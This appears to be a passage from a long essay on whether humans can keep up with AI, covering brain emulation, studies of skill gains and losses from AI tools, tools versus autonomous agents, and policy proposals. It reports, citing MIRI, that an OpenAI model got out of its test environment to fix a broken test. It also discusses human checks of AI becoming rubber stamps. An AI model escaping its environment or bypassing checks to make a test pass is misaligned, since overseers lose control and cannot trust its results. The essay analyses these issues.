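Both results follow from the assumptions. Kitamura uses no measurements of implants, organoids or AI, and a different rule about consent would change the outcome. Patients, for example, can validly consent to an operation without following every step. The model also treats a limit on consent as a limit on ability. On Kitamura's assumptions, a person with a powerful enough machine could compete with AI but would no longer understand most of what the machine was doing on their behalf. That is a real problem, much like the one in Bashkansky's coffee scene, but it concerns control rather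 than competitiveness. Nobody has shown that adding an organoid makes a healthy person smarter, and even if organoids have no limit in principle, they may not grow as fast as AI does.

### Emulating a whole brain

An implant does not make the brain itself any faster. Whole brain emulation would remove that limit on speed by moving the mind into a computer, in four stages.

The first stage of emulating a brain is to scan a preserved one in enough detail to trace every neuron and its connections. Researchers cut the tissue into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. In 2025 an American project called MICrONS published such a map for one cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain. The sample contained about half a billion synapses, and the data took up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is over a million times larger than that sample, so the same method would produce roughly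 two million petabytes.

The next stage is to turn the map into a working model, with equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The fruit fly is the best example so far. In 2024 a large collaboration finished mapping the roughly 139,000 neurons in an adult fly's brain, and Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simulation from the map. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested. In 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a version of the model to a simulated body that could walk, groom itself and feed. The brain map didn't include the nerve cord, which controls the details of leg movement, so other software had to control those details.

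These simulations are far from a complete fly. Shiu's model applies the same simple rule to every neuron, leaves out many of the brain's chemical signals, and can't learn. In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the 302 neurons of an even simpler animal, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does, partly because the diagram doesn't show how strong each connection is.

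Benson-Tilsen considers learning the most neglected problem. Scientists understand fairly well what a neuron does in less than a second, such as how it fires. They know much less about processes that take longer than about five seconds, in which connections strengthen or fade and genes switch on and off. An emulation without these processes might answer a simple question, but it couldn't remember the conversation or get better at anything, so nobody could use it for years of research. A scan can't easily reveal these processes because it records a brain at a single moment.

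Running the model would probably be easier. In a 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain in real time with simple firing neurons would take about 10^18 calculations a second, a rate the largest supercomputers can now reach. Including the electrical behavior of each part of every neuron would take about 10,000 times as many calculations.

The last stage is to speed up the emulation. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would experience a year in about nine hours, and an emulation of someone who produced 10 bits a second would produce 10,000. Engineers could also copy it, inspect its workings and test small improvements. Emulation therefore removes the bottleneck in thinking that implants do not remove. It might still fall behind AI, because the same chips could run software designed for them instead of a copy of an evolved brain.

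### What partial success could do

Research on emulation might also speed up AI before it produced an emulated person. If scientists worked out how a small patch of cortex learns, AI developers could use the method without waiting for anyone to scan and simulate a whole brain. Benson-Tilsen calls this extremely dangerous, because an AI using the method would not be limited to the size of a skull. MIRI has the same concern about decoding the brain's data format for implants.

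AI has since become very capable with little help from neuroscience, so an insight from the brain is less likely to be what makes advanced AI possible. But people still learn from far less data than AI systems do, and a company that discovered how would have a strong reason to use the discovery. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* also expects advanced AI to help develop emulation, in which case emulations would arrive after the systems they were supposed to keep up with.

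A partly successful emulation could also be unreliable. According to Benson-Tilsen, the deeper parts of the brain, which are most involved in motivation, vary more in structure than the cortex and would be harder to model. Engineers might fill the gaps with whatever made the emulation work, and produce a mind that reasoned like the original but wanted different things.

### Would the person survive?

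Even if an emulation behaved exactly like the person whose brain was scanned, the philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), doubts that the person would have survived. Many supporters of uploading think of a person as a pattern of information, like a program that can move from one computer to another. Schneider considers a scan that leaves the original brain unharmed. The person would go home while the emulation ran elsewhere, and the two would have separate experiences, so the emulation would be a copy. It would still be a copy if the scan destroyed the brain.

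Merging with AI can raise the same question more slowly. An electrode that moves a cursor doesn't threaten anyone's identity, and Kitamura's model assigns implants no identity risk. Schneider is concerned with people who gradually replace parts of their brains with chips until little of the original is left. She thinks they might cease to exist at some point, and that nobody knows where that point would be.

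The philosopher David Chalmers argues that a person could survive having their brain gradually replaced with electronics. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he imagines someone who has 1 percent of their brain replaced each month with electronics that do the same job. After 100 months their brain would be entirely electronic, but they would keep living and working throughout, and it seems odd to say that they died in any particular month. The argument is more persuasive about each step than about the whole process, since many small changes can add up to a large one. A house would eventually be gone if someone removed one brick a month, even though no single removal would seem to destroy it.

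Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that strict identity matters less than people think. On his view, if someone wakes up with your memories, character and plans, you have nearly everything you should want from survival, even if two such people wake up and they can't both be you. Many people find this hard to believe about their own death, but it makes the question of identity less important for anyone who mainly wants their work or values to continue.

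It may hardly matter to researchers who hope to solve alignment whether the emulation is the same person, provided it thinks as well and wants the same things, but it matters a great deal for Musk's aim of keeping present people relevant. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* raises a separate objection, that Altman's merger would make the human species extinct. That could happen even if every individual survived the merger, because there might be no biological humans left.

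Experiments are unlikely to settle the dispute about individuals, because an accurate emulation would remember agreeing to the procedure and report that it had worked, whether or not Schneider was right.

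## Does working with AI make people more capable?

Researchers can test AI tools as a form of augmentation much more easily than implants or emulations, because the tools require no surgery or new biology and many people already use them every day. Whether the tools make people more capable depends on what researchers measure. Someone who writes a program with an AI assistant may finish it sooner. A month later, without the assistant, they may be a better or worse programmer than if they had never used it. The assistant might also have written a better program alone.

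A person's output with AI, their ability without it, and what they add beyond what the AI could do alone can each rise or fall separately. A company that only wants good software cares about output. Researchers who must catch a future AI's mistakes need to be able to work without AI, and anyone who hopes to stay useful alongside AI has to add something to what it can do.

### What people produce with AI

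Most experiments measure people's output while they have access to AI, and most find a benefit. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a study of a call center in which workers with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more problems. But AI can make people perform worse on tasks where it is unreliable. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to solve a problem that was beyond the model's abilities. Newer models fail on fewer tasks, but users still have to notice which tasks those are.

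Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. Nearly half used it every day. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. A laboratory's backlog can grow faster even when the laboratory tests more ideas. If it used to have ten ideas a month and test eight, and now has twenty and tests ten, its backlog grows by ten ideas a month instead of two.

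Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that experiments remain slow and expensive. A longer list of hypotheses could still be useful if scientists or their AI tools can tell which are worth testing.

Google and Google DeepMind, which sell or develop AI, carried out the survey with a group at MIT. All of its figures are the scientists' own estimates, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI programming tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at estimating how much time they save.

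### How people dropped out of computer chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can also do the job alone. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large online tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which players could use any computer help. Teams of people and programs, called centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best programs. Two American amateurs with three computers won the 2005 event, although some opponents were grandmasters who also had computers.

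The amateurs could win because finding good moves was not the person's main job. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person usually decided which program to follow when several disagreed. Someone who had studied the programs could learn, for example, that one attacked well and another was better at endings.

That skill lost its value as the programs improved. Their remaining weaknesses became too rare and subtle for a person to spot, so a person who overruled a program usually replaced a good move with a worse one. Later, when programs with very different designs appeared, it became useful again for a person to choose between them. But according to Marginal Revolution, a program now makes that choice too.

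In most work, unlike chess, someone also has to decide what counts as a good result. Even if software designs better buildings than an architect can, the architect may still be the one who knows what the client wants.

### Does a person improve on the AI in other work?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

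The outcome depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73 percent of the time on both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
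|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, the person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision, so they had to know when to overrule it. People who knew birds could often recognize the AI's mistakes, but people who judged hotel reviews only slightly better than chance had no good way to tell when it was wrong.

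The kind of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 on creative tasks such as writing, although there were too few creative-task experiments to be confident that the gain was real.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they again did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

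It's less clear that the pattern holds for the strongest models of 2026. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are a year or more out of date by publication. Stronger models would presumably outperform people on more tasks, and adding a person has made results worse when the model was already better alone. An employer would then have a reason to remove the person.

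One way to avoid this is to give people and AI different parts of a job, so nobody has to guess when to overrule the AI. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments fixed such a division in advance. In the newer analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than the rest, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work only helps if the person is better than the AI at some part of the job, or at least good enough at it to free the AI for something else.

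Both analyses leave out some of the most interesting cases, the tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone. They can't show whether working together helps on such tasks, because an experiment must have a score for each partner working alone. They would not include, for example, the mathematicians who first understood an AI's proof and then explained it to others.

### Evidence that people lose skills

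A 2025 study of Polish doctors raised concern that using AI could weaken their ability to work without it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. They compared 795 colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations before the introduction and 22.4 percent after (summarized in Zhou 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

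Zhou cautions that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't correct for. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found growths of at least five millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had AI and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but afterward they showed no significant lasting gain and no loss.

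Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on their other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. People might look less carefully while they are used to having help and become careful again later. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because its margin of error includes a fall in the experienced doctors' rate to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland.

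Schools provide stronger evidence because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in mathematics. The trial took place in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school and involved four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students who could use an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse than them when they later had to work without it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had used AI were too optimistic about their learning.

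*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect after about 15 minutes. In the better controlled of its two experiments with fractions, 585 adults worked through problems, and about half could ask GPT-5 for help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. The AI group solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. Pay didn't depend on participants' answers, so some people may have lost patience with doing sums by hand rather than the ability to do them.

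Shen and Tamkin tested 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years of experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, and half had an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster and scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

These experiments lasted minutes or weeks, while Yao followed 10,419 competitive programmers on the practice site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for likely signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among programmers who had not reached the major contests that ban AI, those with stronger signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6 percent of the average gain. Yao found no clear difference among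 those who had reached these contests. Recent entrants whose practice shifted most toward this pattern belonged to teams that did somewhat better in the international collegiate finals.

Yao interprets the results to mean that the best programmers use AI to practice more effectively, while others use it to avoid practice. That's plausible, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, so the finalists' results could reflect growing skill that had nothing to do with AI.

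### Evidence that people learn from AI

Professional Go players seem to have improved a great deal. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Each grade compared the player's estimated chance of winning after the move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016, when the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol and other strong programs soon followed.

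Memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Moves that differed from the program's choice, about 60 percent of the total, also got better. So did moves well into the game, even though by move 21, 99 percent of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. There is no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, but it's hard to think of another cause for such a sudden change.

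Chess grandmasters also learned from a machine in an experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues. For *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the team searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, for concepts that appeared in its games but seemed to be missing from human games. They kept only the concepts they could teach to a weaker version of the program.

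Four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles that illustrated some of these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, which created a weakness that made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. Together the grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. One player went from none correct to 42 percent, and another only from 38 percent to 44. There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the overall gain came from practice or from easier puzzles.

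The benefit may be larger for players with more to learn. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Most of the gains went to weaker players, and those at world-champion level did not improve.

Trials of AI tutors have had mixed results. Bastani and colleagues gave a third group of students a chatbot that offered hints without revealing the answer. These students did 127 percent better on the practice problems, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they only matched the students without AI on the test, so the hints prevented the harm but didn't produce any extra learning.

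Other trials found that people learned more with AI help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people who studied mathematics. Those who received help written by ChatGPT gained 17 percent, compared with 1.85 percent for those who received none. In a 2025 trial by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, Harvard physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor at home as from a well-designed class, and in less time. But they took the test right after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

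So far, more powerful models don't seem to be better teachers. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* pooled many experiments and found no significant difference between versions of ChatGPT. An AI tutor's behavior may matter more than the extent of its knowledge.

Some people also learn on the job. Yao notes that when the call center's AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before getting it. They had apparently picked up some of its better answers.

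### Who does the thinking?

Most of the people who improved had to think for themselves at some point. Go professionals compete without a computer, so they find out whether they have understood what they learned from it. The grandmasters attempted each puzzle before they saw the solution. Students with the ordinary chatbot could get an answer before trying anything themselves.

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used the AI in several ways, and their quiz scores differed greatly:

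| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

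The groups are tiny, but they suggest that trying first isn't essential. The two people with the highest scores let the AI write the code and then worked to understand it. The four with the lowest scores spent the longest on the task, so time alone didn't help.

People chose these methods themselves, and more capable or curious people may have chosen better ones. Liu and colleagues' experiment shows how much this can matter. People who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the fraction problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76 percent. But people who had the AI and ignored it solved 89 percent, while people who never had it solved 77 percent. Since ignoring an AI doesn't improve anyone's skill with fractions, the people who ignored it must have been better or more motivated from the start, although all the groups had done about equally well on three easy questions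 beforehand.

Bastani and colleagues' trial avoids this problem because the researchers decided which students got answers and which got hints. The comparison is imperfect because the hint-giving version also had the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot often made mistakes. Still, the trial is the best evidence that the design of an AI tool can determine whether its users lose ability.

Experience probably matters too. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, all of whom later did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. A senior lawyer can judge an AI's draft and learn from what it does well, while a beginner may not be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

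Losing a skill such as long division does little harm if people no longer need it. But people who supervise AI will need to be able to find its errors for as long as it makes them. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across populations, because usage records show what people produce with AI and not what they could do alone. Fan proposes that researchers link consenting users' records to their results on tests taken without AI, and vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback.

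## Why build autonomous systems rather than tools for people?

A tutor that gives hints protects a student's skills better than one that gives answers. But a company that needs a program mostly cares about getting the finished program, and AI developers increasingly sell systems that do the whole job.

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the usual distinction between tools and agents (autonomous systems). Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky hoped that even a very capable AI could work like Google Maps.

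### The case for tools

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson traces the interest in human-like machines to Alan Turing's test of 1950, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's. A machine that imitates a worker can replace the worker, who then has little power to bargain for a share of the company's earnings. If the machine lets the worker do something new, the company still needs the worker. Brynjolfsson adds that imitation is an unambitious goal, because automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks pottery, tunics and bloodletting without the labor, but no vaccines.

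Whether a machine strengthens or weakens workers also depends on the market. If a software tool lets one accountant do the work of five, and clients don't want five times as much accounting, up to four of those five may lose their jobs.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument to governments in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live off oil to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine expect institutions that live off AI to neglect people in much the same way, as in gradual disempowerment. They therefore want institutions to keep needing people for as long as possible. They compare a person directing AI systems to a chief executive, who can be useful even if someone else in the company is better at each task.

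The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, worries more about control than wages. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He expects AGI to lead to superintelligence. He says a person could control a superintelligence about as well as a fern could control General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted.

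| Proposal | What to build | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| *The Turing Trap* | AI that lets people do things they couldn't do before | Too much effort on imitating what workers already do, though no ban |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | Systems that do part of a job under human direction, and models that individuals and small firms can adapt to their own knowledge | Single agents that set goals, plan and act; AI that owns assets or shares, or serves as a senior executive or director |
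| Aguirre | Narrow systems, general systems that can't act by themselves, and general systems of roughly human ability | AGI without strong guarantees of safety; any system that uses more than 10^27 calculations in training or 10^20 a second in operation |

Aguirre wants an international agency to enforce the limits on computing power. He also wants strict limits on releasing powerful models for anyone to modify, because users can remove the safeguards. Drago and Laine favor open models and fear that an authority able to control AI everywhere would no longer need anyone's consent. They would make widespread AI safer by building defenses, such as ultraviolet lamps that kill airborne germs and software with fewer security flaws. That plan works only if the defenses are in place before many people have dangerous AI.

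Drago and Laine accept that tools won't keep people competitive forever. They cited a trend under which AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability in almost seven years. METR's newer figures suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete now doubles every 3.6 months instead of every seven, which would shorten the wait to about three and a half years.

### Why acting makes a system better at thinking

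Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools even at answering questions. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose just to answer the question. It can also decide what to look up, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A clinical trial that stops as soon as the result is clear needs fewer patients than one with a fixed number. Similarly, an AI that can run its own program and read the error messages doesn't have to get everything right the first time.

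The argument that an agent can always imitate a tool assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. Language models also learn much of what they know by predicting text that people have already written, which requires no action. But companies now give models a good deal of further training by scoring their attempts at tasks, and METR measures time horizons for agents that act and respond to the results.

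Many actions that improve an AI's thinking are fairly harmless. A system could search a library and test code on an isolated computer, but ask a person before sending an email or spending money. Branwen's point about learning is therefore a strong argument against AI that only answers questions, but a weaker one for removing people from decisions that affect the outside world, for which the main argument is cost.

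### The price of waiting for a person

Suppose a task takes ten hours, and a person spends two of them checking the work. If AI does the other eight hours' work 100 times faster, that part takes just under five minutes, and the whole task takes about two hours and five minutes. It is 4.8 times faster than before. Even an AI that worked instantly could make it only five times faster, because the two hours of checking would remain. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

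speedup = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that goes to human checking, and s is how much faster the rest becomes.

| Human share of original time | Rest 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

If the human share of the work is 20 percent, a company that already has an AI 100 times faster than people gains almost nothing from one that is 1,000 times faster. Halving the time people spend checking would nearly double the company's speed. As AI gets faster, companies therefore gain more from cutting the human share than from buying better AI. Branwen gives the example of high-frequency trading, where programs compete to trade within a fraction of a second and firms can't have many people in the process.

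Amdahl's law describes how soon one task finishes. A company with many tasks can keep its agents busy by starting them on the next one while a person checks the last. But a person who takes two hours over each check can approve only four tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents the company runs.

Checking an AI's work is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed its cost on average. Suppose checking a task takes two hours and costs $200, the AI makes a serious mistake in one task out of 100, and the checker catches half of those mistakes. A company would spend $40,000 on 200 checks to prevent one mistake, so checking is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than that. If the AI improves to one mistake in 1,000 tasks, the threshold rises to $400,000. Checking is worth even less if the checker sometimes overrules correct work.

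Companies also tend to count only the losses they would bear. If others would bear nine-tenths of the damage, the $40,000 threshold rises to $400,000 in total damage, and the company will skip many checks that would be worthwhile for society. It can keep some protection cheaply by checking only the steps it can't undo, such as deleting data, or by having software check the work, as Lean does for proofs.

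### How much work people delegate

Research at OpenAI shows that AI agents still work autonomously better on some tasks than others. Its agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, OpenAI reported that the success rate rose from 13 percent in March 2026 to 35 percent in October. The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. Agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure.

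OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). TechRadar notes that seemingly finished work can need a lot of correction. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's previous report, from September, found that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

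People still supplied most of the ideas. The researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said the main idea had been their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a 2024 model. Brynjolfsson's distinction is hard to apply here, because the same system extends the researcher who uses it and replaces the engineer the researcher might have hired.

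Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior positions there fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents under employees' direct supervision worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even nontechnical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote.

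Business Today adds that the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. Without that wait, a session could take as little as a fifth of the time. Setting up and supervising agents grew from 10 percent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Employees are still involved, but more of their work is managing agents.

AI companies adopt their own products earlier than almost anyone else, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks a wider group of people and classifies their use of Claude as collaboration or delegation. In the September 2025 report, about half of conversations in the Claude app were delegation, compared with 77 percent of use by businesses that had built Claude into their own software. By November 2025, 52 percent of use in the app was collaboration and 45 percent was delegation. These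 figures are a year old and probably understate how much work people delegate, because a five-minute conversation counts as much as a job that runs for hours.

### Can design or law separate tools from agents?

Turning a tool into an agent can take very little code. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, but within weeks of its release in March 2023, programmers had written Auto-GPT. This program prompts the model for the next step toward a goal, carries it out, feeds the result back and repeats. Auto-GPT worked badly because GPT-4 often got stuck or lost track of the task, but a more capable model can succeed with much the same loop.

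Aguirre anticipates this problem by counting a system as autonomous if people could easily make it so. He also admits in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very capable general AI that nobody can easily turn into an agent. By his definitions, the leading models of late 2026 probably combine all three properties, since they match experts at many kinds of work and can work on a programming job for hours without help. Under his plan, their developers would have needed government approval before training them.

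Developers may also get more autonomy than they intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of MIRI's online supplement, argues that AI systems become more driven as companies train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If MIRI is right, a company can't make a powerful system passive just by selling it as an assistant, although it can still limit which accounts and machines the system can reach.

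Courts have already had to decide when software is only advising a person. European data-protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. The restrictions can therefore apply even when a person signs off on the result, but someone has to investigate how much that person actually decides. Branwen sees signs that the people overseeing American military drones are turning into rubber stamps, even though the Pentagon has promised to keep them in control.

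Drago and Laine's ban on AI owners and directors would be easier to enforce, because company registers record who holds those positions. But it wouldn't prevent a human director from approving everything an AI recommended.

Computing power is even easier to measure, and only a few companies make advanced chips. Aguirre suggests building chips that stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their license to perform a certain number of calculations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's results in five years with about a hundredth of the computation. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and it would eventually cover fairly ordinary computers.

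### Changing the incentives

Aguirre's liability proposal could take effect sooner and would directly change what companies gain by removing people. Developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm it caused even if they had not been careless. They would face only ordinary liability if they showed that a system was weak, narrow, passive or safe. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay for all the damage would again check the work whenever a mistake would cost more than $40,000.

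Liability works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that, so it has no more financial reason to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster than a $100 billion one. After human extinction, nobody could bring a lawsuit. Aguirre therefore also proposes licenses and caps on computing power, which apply before any harm occurs.

Brynjolfsson would use taxes and training, and doesn't want to slow technology down. He points out that the United States taxes labor more heavily than capital, which rewards companies for replacing people even when the machine is no better. Employers and employees together pay payroll taxes of 15.3 percent on most wages, while a company pays no such tax on its use of AI. Removing that difference could change a company's decision when people and AI cost about the same, but it would hardly matter if AI cost a twentieth as much as a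 postdoc, as one young mathematician imagined.

In 2026, some proposals came from AI developers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, OpenAI asked that laboratories be required to report signs of AI improving itself. Reporting would give governments earlier warning, but it wouldn't reduce the resources that human checking takes. A voluntary slowdown would give an advantage to any company that refused to join. Binding rules remove that advantage among the companies they cover, which is why Aguirre considers an agreement between the United States and China essential.

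### What would people give up?

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" without AGI, because narrower systems can already do a great deal. AlphaFold, for example, needed about 100,000 times less computation than GPT-4. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this a real drawback. Results in mathematics suggest the delay could be considerable. Most of those OpenAI released in October needed only a single prompt, and many would have taken much longer if a person had been required to direct each step.

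Restricting autonomy might delay progress less in medicine. Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test. A tool that lets researchers design drugs ten times faster shortens the total from ten years to 8.2. An autonomous system that designs them 100 times faster shortens it to 8.02 years, which saves only about two more months. The loss would be larger if autonomous systems found better drugs or explored many diseases that human researchers had no time for. It would also be larger in software, where testing is quick and waiting for a person takes up more of the total time.

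Aguirre argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still benefit. That is doubtful for people who are old or ill today. About 60 million people die each year, and AGI that arrives later can't help those whom faster medical progress would have saved.

But a small reduction in existential risk could outweigh a large loss of this kind. Even if restricting autonomy slowed medicine enough to cause 10 million deaths, it would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point. That counts only the roughly eight billion people alive now. Whether a restriction would lower the risk at all is harder to judge. If it applied only to careful developers, it could increase the danger by leaving less careful ones in the lead.

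## Would smarter people make AI less dangerous, and could they arrive in time?

Holding AI back would give people time, but they would still have to decide how to use it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two MIRI leaders who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest using it to make some researchers smarter than anyone alive today. The book's online supplement sets out the argument in *Why would making humans smarter help?*

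### The case for enhancing researchers

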